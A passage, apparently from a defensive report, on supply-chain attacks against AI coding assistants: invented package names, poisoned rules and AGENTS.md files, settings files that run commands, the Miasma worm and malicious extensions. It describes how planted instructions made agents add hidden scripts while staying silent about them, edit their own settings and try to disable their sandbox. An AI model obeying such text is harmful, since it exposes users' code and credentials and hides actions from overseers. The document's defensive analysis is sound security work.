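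Isolation works against more kinds of attack, because it limits what malicious code can reach once it runs. LiteLLM's developers are splitting their build process into separate environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of tests. A compromised scanner would then have no access to the publishing password. Separate environments alone would not have stopped the attack on Ultralytics, because the attacker's workflow already had no access to the publishing credentials and got around this through the shared cache. PyPI therefore advises projects not to use shared caches when building releases.

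The same idea applies to companies that install packages. If the router company installs and tests new packages on a machine without cloud passwords or publishing tokens, a credential stealer can take little from it, and a worm cannot use it to publish anything. A developer's own laptop usually has keys accumulated over years in the home folder.

### Trusted publishing

A password that lasts for years is valuable to a thief long after the theft. Trusted publishing replaces it with a short-lived credential for a particular build process. PyPI and npm both offer it. It works roughly as follows:

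1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the build system issues a signed statement naming the repository and the workflow.
3. The registry checks the statement against the maintainer's settings and, if they match, gives the workflow a credential that soon expires.
4. The workflow uploads the release.

With trusted publishing, the build system holds no permanent publishing password that an attacker could steal and use later. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, which is probably right if LiteLLM had also made two other changes. It would have had to move its releases off CircleCI, which is not among the four services that PyPI lists as supporting trusted publishing. It would also have had to keep the scanner out of the publishing workflow, because any code running inside that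 workflow can request a valid credential.

Ultralytics already used trusted publishing when attackers compromised the project. Its genuine workflow uploaded the first two malicious versions through trusted publishing, and the attackers uploaded the next two with the old token. PyPI still lets projects keep ordinary tokens alongside trusted publishing because not every build system supports the newer method. A project that switches therefore gains little until it deletes its old tokens.

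Requiring human approval reduces the remaining risk. PyPI lets a project require that a person confirm each release, and Nx now requires this, with two-factor authentication, for all its packages. An attacker who can start the publishing workflow then needs a maintainer to approve the release. This might not have protected Ultralytics, because its maintainers might well have approved a release that looked normal in the source code.

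Trusted publishing also depends on the registry identifying the right repository, which npm did not always do. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a finding by the company Bloom Security that npm identified trusted repositories by name and not by permanent identification number. GitHub names can change hands, so if a project moves and someone else manages to register its old address, a registry that checks only the name could accept the newcomer's releases as genuine, even though the newcomer has stolen nothing. The same weakness allows a stranger to take over an abandoned account name on a model hub.

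Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over ten million downloads between them, an average of fewer than 7,000 each over their whole lifetime. LiteLLM gets at least 15 million in a week, so most of the affected packages must be little used. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. Bloom says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the packages, but this does not show that anyone had tampered with the package.

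By the company's count, AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, not including dependencies. A developer is unlikely to review that many by hand. PyPI recommends setting a waiting period once for the whole computer, so that it applies every time someone runs the installer. It will then also apply to an agent that uses the same installer and settings, unless the agent overrides them.

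## Package names invented by language models

Slopsquatting exploits package names invented by language models, whereas a lookalike package relies on someone mistyping a real name. ENISA's 2025 review mentioned slopsquatting only as a new term. A model that answers from memory sometimes recommends a package that has never existed. If an engineer at the router company tries to install it, the installer reports an error and the engineer looks for something else. But if an attacker has since registered the name on PyPI or npm, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs.

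Registering a package name is free and takes only an email address, but it is hard for an attacker to know which name to register. A name that a model invents only once is of almost no use, because the next user will probably get a different one. The attacker does far better with a name that comes up whenever someone asks a certain question, since everyone who asks it later is a potential victim.

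### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They asked 16 models for Python and JavaScript code, using questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They took package names from the install commands in 576,000 code samples, and also asked each model which packages were needed. The models named a package 2.23 million times. In 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist, and the invented names included 205,474 distinct ones.

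To test whether invented names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name reappeared every time, and in 39% it never did. Repeating a prompt a few times is therefore enough to distinguish most of the recurring names from the random ones.

Most of the invented names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, while 37.9% differed by three to five characters and 48.6% by six or more. A registry that blocks near-copies of popular names would let most of them through. Of the invented Python package names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm. 81% of the names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, which limited an attacker's reach.

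In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries. The models were released between October 2025 and March 2026 and included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse, according to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).

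| Models | Share of named packages that did not exist |
|---|---|
| 13 open models, 2024 study | 21.7% |
| 3 commercial models, 2024 study | 5.2% |
| 5 leading models, 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| 8 small open models, 2026, Python only | 24.7% |
| The same small models with a list of relevant real packages in the prompt | 11.5% |

The lowest rate of invented names among Churilov's models was 3.63%, no better than the lowest in the older study, 3.59%. The comparison is rough because Churilov also took names from import lines, which often differ from the package names. Correcting for this mismatch and other errors lowered the rates by about a fifth. The prompts had also been public for over a year, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

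Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. The models likely share these names because they learned from the same tutorials, some of which call a package by an informal name. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach the users of four companies' models at once.

### Assistants that search and install

The models Churilov tested answered from memory, but a coding assistant can check that a package exists before suggesting it. The security company TrendAI reports that live checks in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor reduce invented names but do not eliminate them. There seems to be no published rate for such assistants comparable to Churilov's.

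In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), coding assistants corrected obvious misspellings of package names in project instructions in nearly every run. But they sometimes missed plausible variants, such as a name without its hyphen, and they installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time.

Coding assistants can also guess a project's address instead of looking it up, and get it wrong. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked assistants to download a popular GitHub project by name. The full address includes the owner's account name, which users rarely mention. Models without search tools gave a wrong owner for 92% of recent trending projects. When the researchers put their own repository at a commonly invented address, six coding assistants each fetched it in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts. The attack tests used only one project, so the rates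 for other projects could be quite different.

Sometimes the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models complied with a request to use a nonexistent npm package. The largest gave an install command, a usage example and a security tip. In another case, a model described a nonexistent package for cleaning web content as a Microsoft product, which would give a developer less reason to check it.

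The rate at which language models invent package names has changed less than the way packages are installed. In 2024, a developer usually saw the name before running the install command. An assistant with permission to install software may now invent a name and install a package under it without anyone seeing the name.

### From inventions to installations

The expected number of installations of one registered name is

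*E* = *N* × *h* × *r* × *i*.

Here *N* is the number of coding requests, *h* is the average number of invented package names per request, *r* is the share of those names that match the attacker's package, and *i* is the share of those matches that lead to an installation.

The five models Churilov tested mentioned invented package names 6,363 times in 199,840 answers, so *h* is about 0.032. The 104 shared names account for 2,699 of those mentions, or 26 each on average, so *r* is about 0.0041. In a million similar requests, an average shared name would appear about 130 times. If one appearance in ten led to an installation, the attacker would get about 13 installations.

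A name that appeared only once in Churilov's data would come up about five times in a million requests, leading to an expected 0.5 installations. But if 10,000 people asked a question to which their model always gave the same invented name, that name would get 1,000 installations with the same *i*.

*i* is a guess. It would be nearer 1 for an assistant that installs whatever the model names, and nearer 0 for a careful developer. Churilov's prompts are also not a representative sample of developers' requests. Still, 13 installations is few compared with what an attacker could get by hijacking a popular package such as LiteLLM.

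### Harmless registrations and malicious ones

Researchers have shown that people and programs install packages whose names models invented. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that Bar Lanyado found models repeatedly recommending a Python package, huggingface-cli, that did not exist. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in early 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Durnas adds in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions of a public project. Some of the downloads may therefore have come from people who followed those instructions without consulting a model.

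In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered react-codeshift, an invented package name that blends the names of two real npm packages. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a set of model-written instructions for AI agents, which other people had copied into 237 repositories. After a first day of automated scans, the empty package had one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but the published figures cover only five days.

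Malicious cases are much less clear. In October 2025, Koi Security reported a campaign it called PhantomRaven, which involved 126 malicious npm packages with over 86,000 downloads. The company wrote that the campaign exploited names invented by language models, but it presented no test in which a model suggested one. Many were real package names with a prefix missing, such as unused-imports for eslint-plugin-unused-imports, which is a mistake people also make.

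Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more of these packages. The person behind them then contacted the researchers' company, Endor Labs, denied malicious intent and said the aim was to collect evidence for bug reports. The packages gathered email addresses and details of build systems, but apparently no passwords or keys. Koi Security's earlier account of stolen publishing tokens now looks doubtful, because the code barely changed between the waves. However, the packages contained no notice that users were part of an experiment, and their author kept switching accounts.

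Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes an August 2026 campaign whose packages downloaded malware for Windows, Linux and macOS. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) said the package names appeared to be "AI slop squatted, or randomly generated". Random generation fits better, since many names combined recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words.

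Churilov's data include one firmer link, an npm name that someone registered with malware after the models had invented it. npm removed the package, and nobody knows whether the attacker got the name from a model. Overall, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and some of them may be researchers or defenders. Churilov had accidentally published the list of 104 shared names, but only one of them was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. There was no rush to exploit the list, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect from publishing it.

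As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case in which an attacker registered a package name because models invented it and a victim then installed the package on a model's advice. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, the closest case to a complete attack. In that account, an AI agent recommended an invented package name to an engineer, and an attacker had already published malicious code under that name. The engineer checked the source by hand, as the firm requires, and found a repository only a few days old.

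Download counts cannot fill this gap, and counts of malicious packages include researchers' experiments. OpenSourceMalware reports that bug-bounty researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025.

### Defences once the name is taken

Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until someone registers it. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as invented by models and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py, while tabula is an unrelated tool for formatting text. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half the wrong names from small local models already belonged to poor-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

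**Age and reputation.** A minimum-age rule would have stopped the package at Softjourn, but tabula would pass because its last release was in 2012. An attacker can also let a package age, because a released model will keep suggesting the same name until its developer updates it. Lanyado's empty package shows that popularity is no better a guide. Durnas recommends checking that the package's publisher is the expected maintainer. The engineer should get the maintainer's name from the tool's official documentation, since a model can invent that name too.

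Software can run some of these checks before each installation. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool by Bagmar and Saraf that blocks Python packages if they are misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known to be vulnerable. It caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios, but it reads only install commands, so it misses packages that an assistant writes directly into a project's list of dependencies.

**Reserving names.** Registries can block invented names before attackers claim them. Blocking hundreds of thousands of names is impractical, but the 104 shared names in Churilov's data made up 5% of the distinct invented names and 42% of the mentions. Blocking a short list could therefore remove much of the risk, though different prompts would produce other names. Some of this protection already exists, as PyPI told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of the names on an earlier, longer list open to registration.

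**Changing the model.** Developers can also train a model to invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one of their models on answers that contained only real packages, and its rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. The share of programming tasks it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Developers can avoid retraining by giving a model a list of relevant real packages, but the small models in the table still invented 11.5% of their Python packages when given one.

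**Human approval.** Asking a person to confirm each new dependency helps if the person checks it. The npx tool, which runs npm packages, already asks before it downloads an unfamiliar one, but Eriksen expects most people to just press "y". Softjourn's rule worked because it told the engineer to inspect the source. The router company could ask that every request include a link to the package from the official documentation of the tool it belongs to, and the name of the colleague who checked the package.

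**Approved lists.** The company could then add the package to an internal registry and configure its installers to use only that registry. Trying to install an invented name would produce an error, even if an attacker had registered the name publicly. This would also hold for an assistant working unattended, provided it could not change the setting. Spracklen and colleagues consider lists of known good packages a blunt tool that needs constant updating. That objection is serious for a model that serves millions of developers, but less so for a small company that adds a few packages a month. The list also has to include each approved package's dependencies, or ordinary installations will fail and engineers will look for a way around it.

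## Instruction and settings files that steer coding assistants

A list of approved packages can keep a malicious package out of a project, but a coding assistant also takes instructions from files already in the project. The instruction file in the router company's template might explain how to run the tests or which programming style to use. The model can refuse to follow these instructions, in which case they have no effect.

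The template may also contain settings files, which configure the software around the model. A settings file can make an editor or assistant connect to a server, or run a command whenever someone opens the project. The software does this without any decision by the model, so training that may help a model resist a malicious instruction file gives no protection against a malicious settings file.

### The Rules File Backdoor

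Developers share instruction files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, often under the name "rules files", in public collections and project templates. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, explains how Pillar Security turned one into the attack that ENISA later cited:

1. The researchers wrote a rules file that looked like ordinary advice on building web pages. It also contained instructions written in characters that have no visible shape, so a person reading the file would not see them.
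2. They added the file to a project and asked Cursor for a simple web page.
3. The model read the hidden text along with the rest and added a script from an outside website to the page.
4. Cursor's reply did not mention the script, because the hidden text had told the model to keep quiet about it.

Anyone who later visited the page would run the attacker's script. The file would also affect every team member who used the assistant in that project, and it would often be copied along with the project when someone started a new one from it. Pillar found that the characters were invisible on the GitHub page for reviewing proposed changes, so an attacker could have slipped such a file past the reviewers of a public collection.

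Karliner shows a working example in Cursor and a similar one in Copilot, but gives no success rate and names no victim. Karliner also lists other possible harms, such as weak encryption or leaked passwords, without demonstrating them. The instruction was hidden, but the script was visible in the finished page, so a developer who read the generated code could have caught the attack.

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept that position after Pillar sent more evidence. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. That position is fair for suggestions of a line or two, which a person reads before accepting, but harder to defend for an assistant that writes whole files and runs commands. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) added a warning to its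 website for files that contain hidden text, and referred to Pillar's research in the announcement.

### How often assistants obey

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a larger experiment that measured how often such attacks succeed. They built a test system called AIShellJack with 314 malicious instructions. They took the underlying commands, which cover 70 known attack techniques, from a public collection that security teams use to test their defences, and described each command in neutral technical language. One instruction was to compress the user's home folder, which attackers do before stealing its contents.

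In each test, the system opened a real project with a poisoned rules file, asked the assistant to reorganise the code, and recorded the commands it ran. The assistants were 2025 versions of Cursor (1.2.2) and of Copilot in the editor VS Code (1.102). On a project written in TypeScript, the results were as follows:

| Assistant and model | Share of instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
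| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Across five projects, Cursor's rate with automatic model choice ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%.

Liu and colleagues set both assistants to run commands without asking, and ran each test only once. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a recognisable part of the intended command. When they checked a sample of results by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything the attacker wanted. If that share held across the full range of success rates, 41% to 84%, then roughly 37% to 75% of all attacks did everything the attacker wanted.

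The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's wording and hardly at all on the wording of the developer's request. With each of five different requests, 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded. Of five ways to present the same malicious instructions, three worked in 15 to 19 of 20 tests, one worked once and one never worked. The models were evidently already ignoring some malicious instructions, and the high success rates apply to wording that the researchers knew to be persuasive, though a real attacker could also find such wording by trial and error.

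Denying the assistant access to the command line did not solve the problem. In another 314 tests, the researchers asked Cursor to write the malicious commands into a program file, where they would run when the developer started the program. Cursor did so in 277 of the tests.

More recent tests cover fewer kinds of attack, but assistants still fail them. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in a README, the text that introduces a software project, made agents send private data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. The typical rate may be much lower.

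AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on people who use an assistant to check outside code for security problems. The user only has to ask the assistant to assess a library, and instructions spread across the library's files lead it to run the attacker's program. In the version that The Hacker News (2026) described in July, the README recommended a script for security testing, and the agent ran it without asking. Without this risk, having an assistant examine unfamiliar code before using it would be a sensible precaution.

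### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

All of these were demonstrations, but in October 2026 Forever Security, which published *Markdown Is the New Executable*, reported what looks like a real attack. Its software had stopped Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, from installing a known malicious npm package called function-color on a customer's computer. Codex was following AGENTS.md, an instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

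The file was about 13 kilobytes long and read like routine engineering guidelines. A section near the end contained an instruction for Codex to add an entry to its own settings for a "project tools" server, a small program that Codex would start on launch (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The entry contained the command that installed the malicious package. These settings apply to the whole computer, so a single edit would have made the command run in later sessions too, in any folder.

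Forever Security then tested the attacker's file on an isolated machine. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once.

For Anthropic's Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that presented their own server as a company's internal gateway. In about half the tests, Claude Code changed its settings so that its requests and the user's login token went to that server. Markovic adds that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones. The two rates don't allow a fair comparison of the products, because the files contained different instructions.

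The researchers also showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, under a name set by the page. It is unknown whether this customer's file arrived that way. David cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. The victim then has to start Codex in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows the file only if the victim has made the folder trusted by working there before. Forever Security says that about half its customers run a coding agent in that folder. If most of those customers are companies, one employee doing so could be enough for a company to be counted, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the habit is among developers.

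KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the company sells monitoring for AI agents and that its figures have not been independently checked. It also notes that since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in folders that lack its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md. One planted file can therefore reach users of both Codex and Claude Code, although text written to change Codex's settings might not work on Claude Code.

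Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an assistant that obeys its instruction file is working as intended. That seems too generous, because the companies could make their assistants treat the Downloads folder as untrusted, or ask the user before obeying an instruction file that has appeared since the last session. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public response from either company as of 2 November.

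### Why models cannot reliably tell guidance from an attack

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, trace the problem to the fact that a model receives the developer's request, the instruction file, the source code and any web pages as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the model's structure separates the trusted parts from the rest. Labeling the parts and training the model to respect the labels makes it less likely to obey an attacker but does not rule this out.

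Instruction files would be a problem even if models could perfectly separate instructions from other text, because users want the assistant to obey these files. For example, a file might include a step to run a setup script before starting work. This is ordinary advice in most projects, but in one that an attacker has tampered with, following it starts the malware. The assistant can't tell from the instruction alone who added it or what the script does. It could read the script first, but a script may download its harmful part only when it runs.

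Refusal rates from experiments probably overstate the protection as well. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found that attackers can get past many published defences by adjusting their text to the particular defence. A test with a fixed set of attacks does not account for this.

### Settings that run commands

A settings file can run an attacker's commands directly, so the attacker does not have to persuade a model. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI both let a project name a command that runs at the start of every session, which developers use to prepare their working environment. VS Code can similarly run a task when someone opens a folder. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file of this kind that downloaded and ran code from a public text-sharing page. Google's analysts linked the file to a hacking group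 they were already tracking.

Settings files can also list tool servers, programs that give an assistant extra abilities, such as searching a company's database. Most assistants connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. An entry can name a program to start on the developer's computer, so a malicious entry can run the attacker's program directly. An entry can also give the address of a server elsewhere. If the attacker controls that server, it can send the model further instructions, which again works only if the model follows them.

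Attackers can combine the two mechanisms, as in the Codex file. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Copilot that allowed text hidden in a source file to make the assistant change the editor's settings so that it ran commands without asking. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) lists related flaws in Cursor and Codex.

### The Miasma worm

Attackers used settings files on a large scale in June 2026. The Miasma worm, a descendant of the Shai-Hulud package worms, spread partly through 57 malicious npm packages. On 3 June it also began to write itself into projects on GitHub, as SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) documents. It altered five of one maintainer's projects within 49 seconds. The most popular of these was mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on web pages.

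The change to mantine-datatable, falsely described as a dependency update, added a loader (a program that unpacks and starts other malware) and altered or created five small files that would launch it. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes two more launchers from other infected projects, for the package managers Composer and Bundler.

| Tool | What the worm used | When the loader runs |
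|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Start-up command | When a session starts |
| VS Code | Automatic task | When someone opens the folder |
| npm | Test command | When someone runs the project's tests |
| Composer, Bundler | Package manager's own file | When someone uses the package manager |
| Cursor | Instruction file | When the model follows it |

Only the Cursor file depends on the model. In it, the attackers told the assistant that running the loader was necessary to set up the project. The loader then started a program that, like Shai-Hulud, stole credentials, published them on GitHub and used them to spread.

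Deleting an infected project may not remove the malware. Tenable reports that Miasma and its close relative Mini Shai-Hulud also search the developer's home folder for AI tool settings and add a start-up command to them. The malware then runs again whenever the developer uses one of those tools, even in a clean project.

SafeDep found 123 infected repositories through GitHub's search and published the list on 5 June. Six days later, 86 of them (70%) still contained the loader, 21 were clean, and 16 had disappeared or become private. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* explains that many maintainers had cleaned only the main branch. MeterSphere, a software-testing project, cleaned its main branch on 8 June but left three others infected. The worm had disguised its changes as old work by the real maintainers. SafeDep therefore recommends searching every branch for the loader file and ignoring the author's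 name.

These figures count repositories, and nobody has published how many developers ran the loader. The number of infected repositories was probably higher than 123, because GitHub's search covers only main branches.

The maintainer of mantine-datatable had rebuilt both of his laptops in May, but the attacker got in with a GitHub login token from January. That token still worked because the maintainer had replaced individual tokens without revoking the permission they all belonged to. SafeDep thinks an earlier malicious package had probably stolen the January token.

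### Reading the files before using them

Showing hidden characters works against the Rules File Backdoor as Pillar demonstrated it. VS Code highlights these characters by default, and GitHub now warns about them. A team could also automatically reject any instruction file that contains them, with exceptions for the invisible characters that some emoji and languages need.

However, neither the Codex file nor Miasma's Cursor file needed hidden text, and the instructions in AIShellJack were in plain English. Visible characters can also mislead. daniel.haxx.se's *Detecting malicious Unicode* describes how a contributor to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, replaced one letter in a web address with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet, and no reviewer or automated check detected the change.

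SafeDep advises treating the folders that hold assistants' and editors' settings as executable code in every review. This should work well for settings files. The Miasma launchers that were new files had only 8 to 15 lines, and a line that starts an unfamiliar program stands out. A long instruction file is much harder to judge. The router company's reviewer could look for sentences that tell the assistant to run a program, contact an outside address, change its own settings or hide something from the user. An instruction to hide something is the clearest warning sign, because honest instructions have little reason to include one.

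The company also has to do this review itself, on the branch it plans to use. Miasma's operators used stolen tokens to push their changes straight into projects, so the projects' reviewers may never have seen them.

A dangerous file can also appear after the review. NVIDIA describes a test package that creates an AGENTS.md file when it detects that Codex is running. The file tells Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs without mentioning the change. Such a package can already run code on the developer's computer, so the main benefit to an attacker is that the sabotage looks like the assistant's own work. Recording the hashes of instruction and settings files and comparing them before each session would reveal the new file.

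### Trusting folders and approving commands

Many tools prompt the user to confirm that they trust a folder before the tools act on its contents. Snowflake's *Security* describes a strict version in its assistant, CoCo Desktop, which keeps start-up commands, tool servers, instruction files and file access off until the user agrees. This lets a developer inspect a new project before anything in it can run.

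Asking users whether they trust a project protects them only if the software asks before running the project's code. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) found that Cursor came with this trust prompt switched off, so an automatic task ran as soon as someone opened a folder. Claude Code did ask, but Liu and colleagues cite a flaw, CVE-2025-65099, that let a project's configuration run code before the prompt appeared.

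A user's approval also tends to stay in effect after the files it was based on have changed. The user in the Codex case had presumably trusted the Downloads folder because of the files in it at the time. Cursor had a comparable flaw, called MCPoison. According to Forkast, an attacker could submit a harmless tool-server entry, wait for the user to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one. Tying each approval to the hash of the settings file would fix this, because any change to the file would require a new approval.

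SafeDep's first analysis of Miasma said that opening an infected project was enough to run the loader. Its later article said more precisely that most of these tools ask once for trust, but developers click through without reading. Even an attentive developer might have said yes, because the infected projects were genuine ones that their users already knew.

The same thing happens with requests to run individual commands. Suppose an engineer at the router company gets 60 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Over 220 working days, that makes 13,200 requests, and reading each one for ten seconds would take about 37 hours. After a few weeks of finding nothing wrong, most people would stop looking closely or tell the assistant to stop asking. This approval fatigue gets worse as requests become more frequent.

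Reading a command carefully before approving it does not always help either. Miasma's launchers ran a file called setup.js, an ordinary name in a JavaScript project, and the command did not show what the file did. Approval also doesn't cover malicious code that an assistant writes into a program, because the developer runs that program later.

Some tools ask for approval less often by keeping a list of commands that may run without it. This is safe only if every command not on the list still requires approval. In Cursor before version 2.3, commands built into the shell could run without approval even if the list was empty.

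Approval is more useful for actions that are rare and have lasting consequences. The router company could let its assistant read files and run tests freely, but require a person's approval for a new tool server, a change to the assistant's settings or a connection to an unfamiliar address. An engineer who gets two such requests a week has time to look into them. This rule would have required someone to explicitly approve the Codex file's new server entry.

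### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can reach

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a program can read or change and which servers it can contact. Its limits apply even if nobody recognises an attack. If the router company runs its assistant in a sandbox that contains only the current project, a malicious command cannot read the rest of the engineer's home folder.

The restrictions have to come from outside the assistant. David reports that the Codex file tried to start a second Codex session with the sandbox and approval requests switched off, and to run the installation through a macOS service beyond Codex's control. A separate virtual machine or container (an isolated package of software with its own files) would contain both attempts, provided it has no access to the host's services. The assistant should also be unable to change its own settings, because otherwise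 an attacker could use one session to weaken the restrictions on the next. The company also needs to open unfamiliar projects inside the virtual machine or container, since an automatic task in VS Code could otherwise run on the engineer's own machine before the assistant starts.

Limits on network traffic would block connections to an attacker's private server, but they would have done less against Miasma. It published stolen credentials on GitHub, which few development teams can do without. A company could allow downloads from GitHub and block uploads to repositories other than its own, but a filter that checks only the website's name cannot make this distinction.

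The company should therefore also limit the credentials inside the sandbox. An assistant that works on one project needs, at most, a token for that project, which can expire after a few hours. With such a token, Miasma could have infected only one repository, but the token from mantine-datatable's maintainer was almost five months old and gave access to at least five. After an infection, the company should revoke the whole authorisation behind a GitHub login, since replacing one token can leave older ones valid.

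A sandbox cannot stop malicious code that leaves it as part of the product. In Pillar's demonstration, the assistant wrote a web page with an extra script in it and stole nothing from the developer's computer. To catch the script, someone at the router company has to read the code before release and ask why the page loads anything from an address nobody on the team recognises.

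## Malicious extensions, plugins and skills for coding assistants

The router company's engineers also install add-ons that give their editor or assistant new abilities. Like packages, these come from strangers through public stores. But many start when the editor does and update themselves, so a new version can run on an engineer's computer without anyone choosing to install it.

### What an add-on can do

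An editor extension is a program that runs inside the editor. Cursor and several other AI editors are modified versions of VS Code and use its extension format. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* points out that an extension runs with full system access, so a malicious one can copy source code, login keys and cloud passwords. Like attacks through settings files, these attacks don't involve the assistant's model.

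A plugin extends the assistant and can bundle several components. Red Hat (2026) examined what the components of a Claude Code plugin can do. One is a list of tool servers. If the list includes a remote server, whoever runs that server can change its replies at any time without changing the plugin's files, so reviewing the files again would not reveal the change.

A skill is a folder containing SKILL.md, a text file that explains how to do a particular job, and sometimes scripts. The assistant treats the text as part of its instructions, so a malicious skill can direct it to read sensitive files or contact an outside server. Red Hat calls this the one part of a plugin with no automated defence.

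### How marketplaces check what they publish

Most AI editors based on VS Code get their extensions from Open VSX, a public registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. It supplies Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Amazon's Kiro, and had passed 300 million downloads a month by March 2026 (Loungou, 2026, *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads*).

The Open VSX registry began scanning extensions before publication only after an incident with leaked publishing tokens (Eclipse Foundation, *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, 2025). At first, an attacker could bypass the scans by flooding the registry with requests. The scans then failed to start, and the software let the extension through as if no scanners had been set up. The foundation fixed the flaw after a report in February 2026.

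A marketplace also has to check every version of an extension, because reviewing one version may reveal little about the next. Pluto Security traced a malicious VS Code extension whose first version only opened the Windows calculator, a traditional way to test whether a command runs. About two hours later, its publisher released a version that gave the attacker remote control.

Koi found a different weakness in the editors. Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity had inherited a list of recommended extensions from VS Code, but some of these did not exist on Open VSX. Anyone could have registered a missing name there, and the editors would have recommended that person's extension to developers who had, for example, a PostgreSQL database on their computer. Koi registered a harmless placeholder to demonstrate this. The attack resembles slopsquatting, except that the editor recommended the same name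 to everyone, so an attacker would not have had to guess which name would recur.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, Cursor's extension marketplace delivered malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under the genuine extension's name and identifier. At first it was unclear how they had got there. The technology chief of Phorion, a security company, said they came from Anthropic's official marketplace account, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*. An independent researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked". An Anthropic employee replied that the company's systems and employees' laptops had not been compromised, and that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy Anthropic had not built.

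Cursor's later findings support Anthropic. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes the route:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for its customers, a key to a store of data. The store held records of coding sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training models.
2. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the records. A few contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed.
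3. Those credentials gave the attacker access to some of Cursor's internal tools, which held further credentials.
4. The attacker used one of these to put the malicious copies directly on the marketplace's cache, the store of files from which Cursor delivers extensions to its users.

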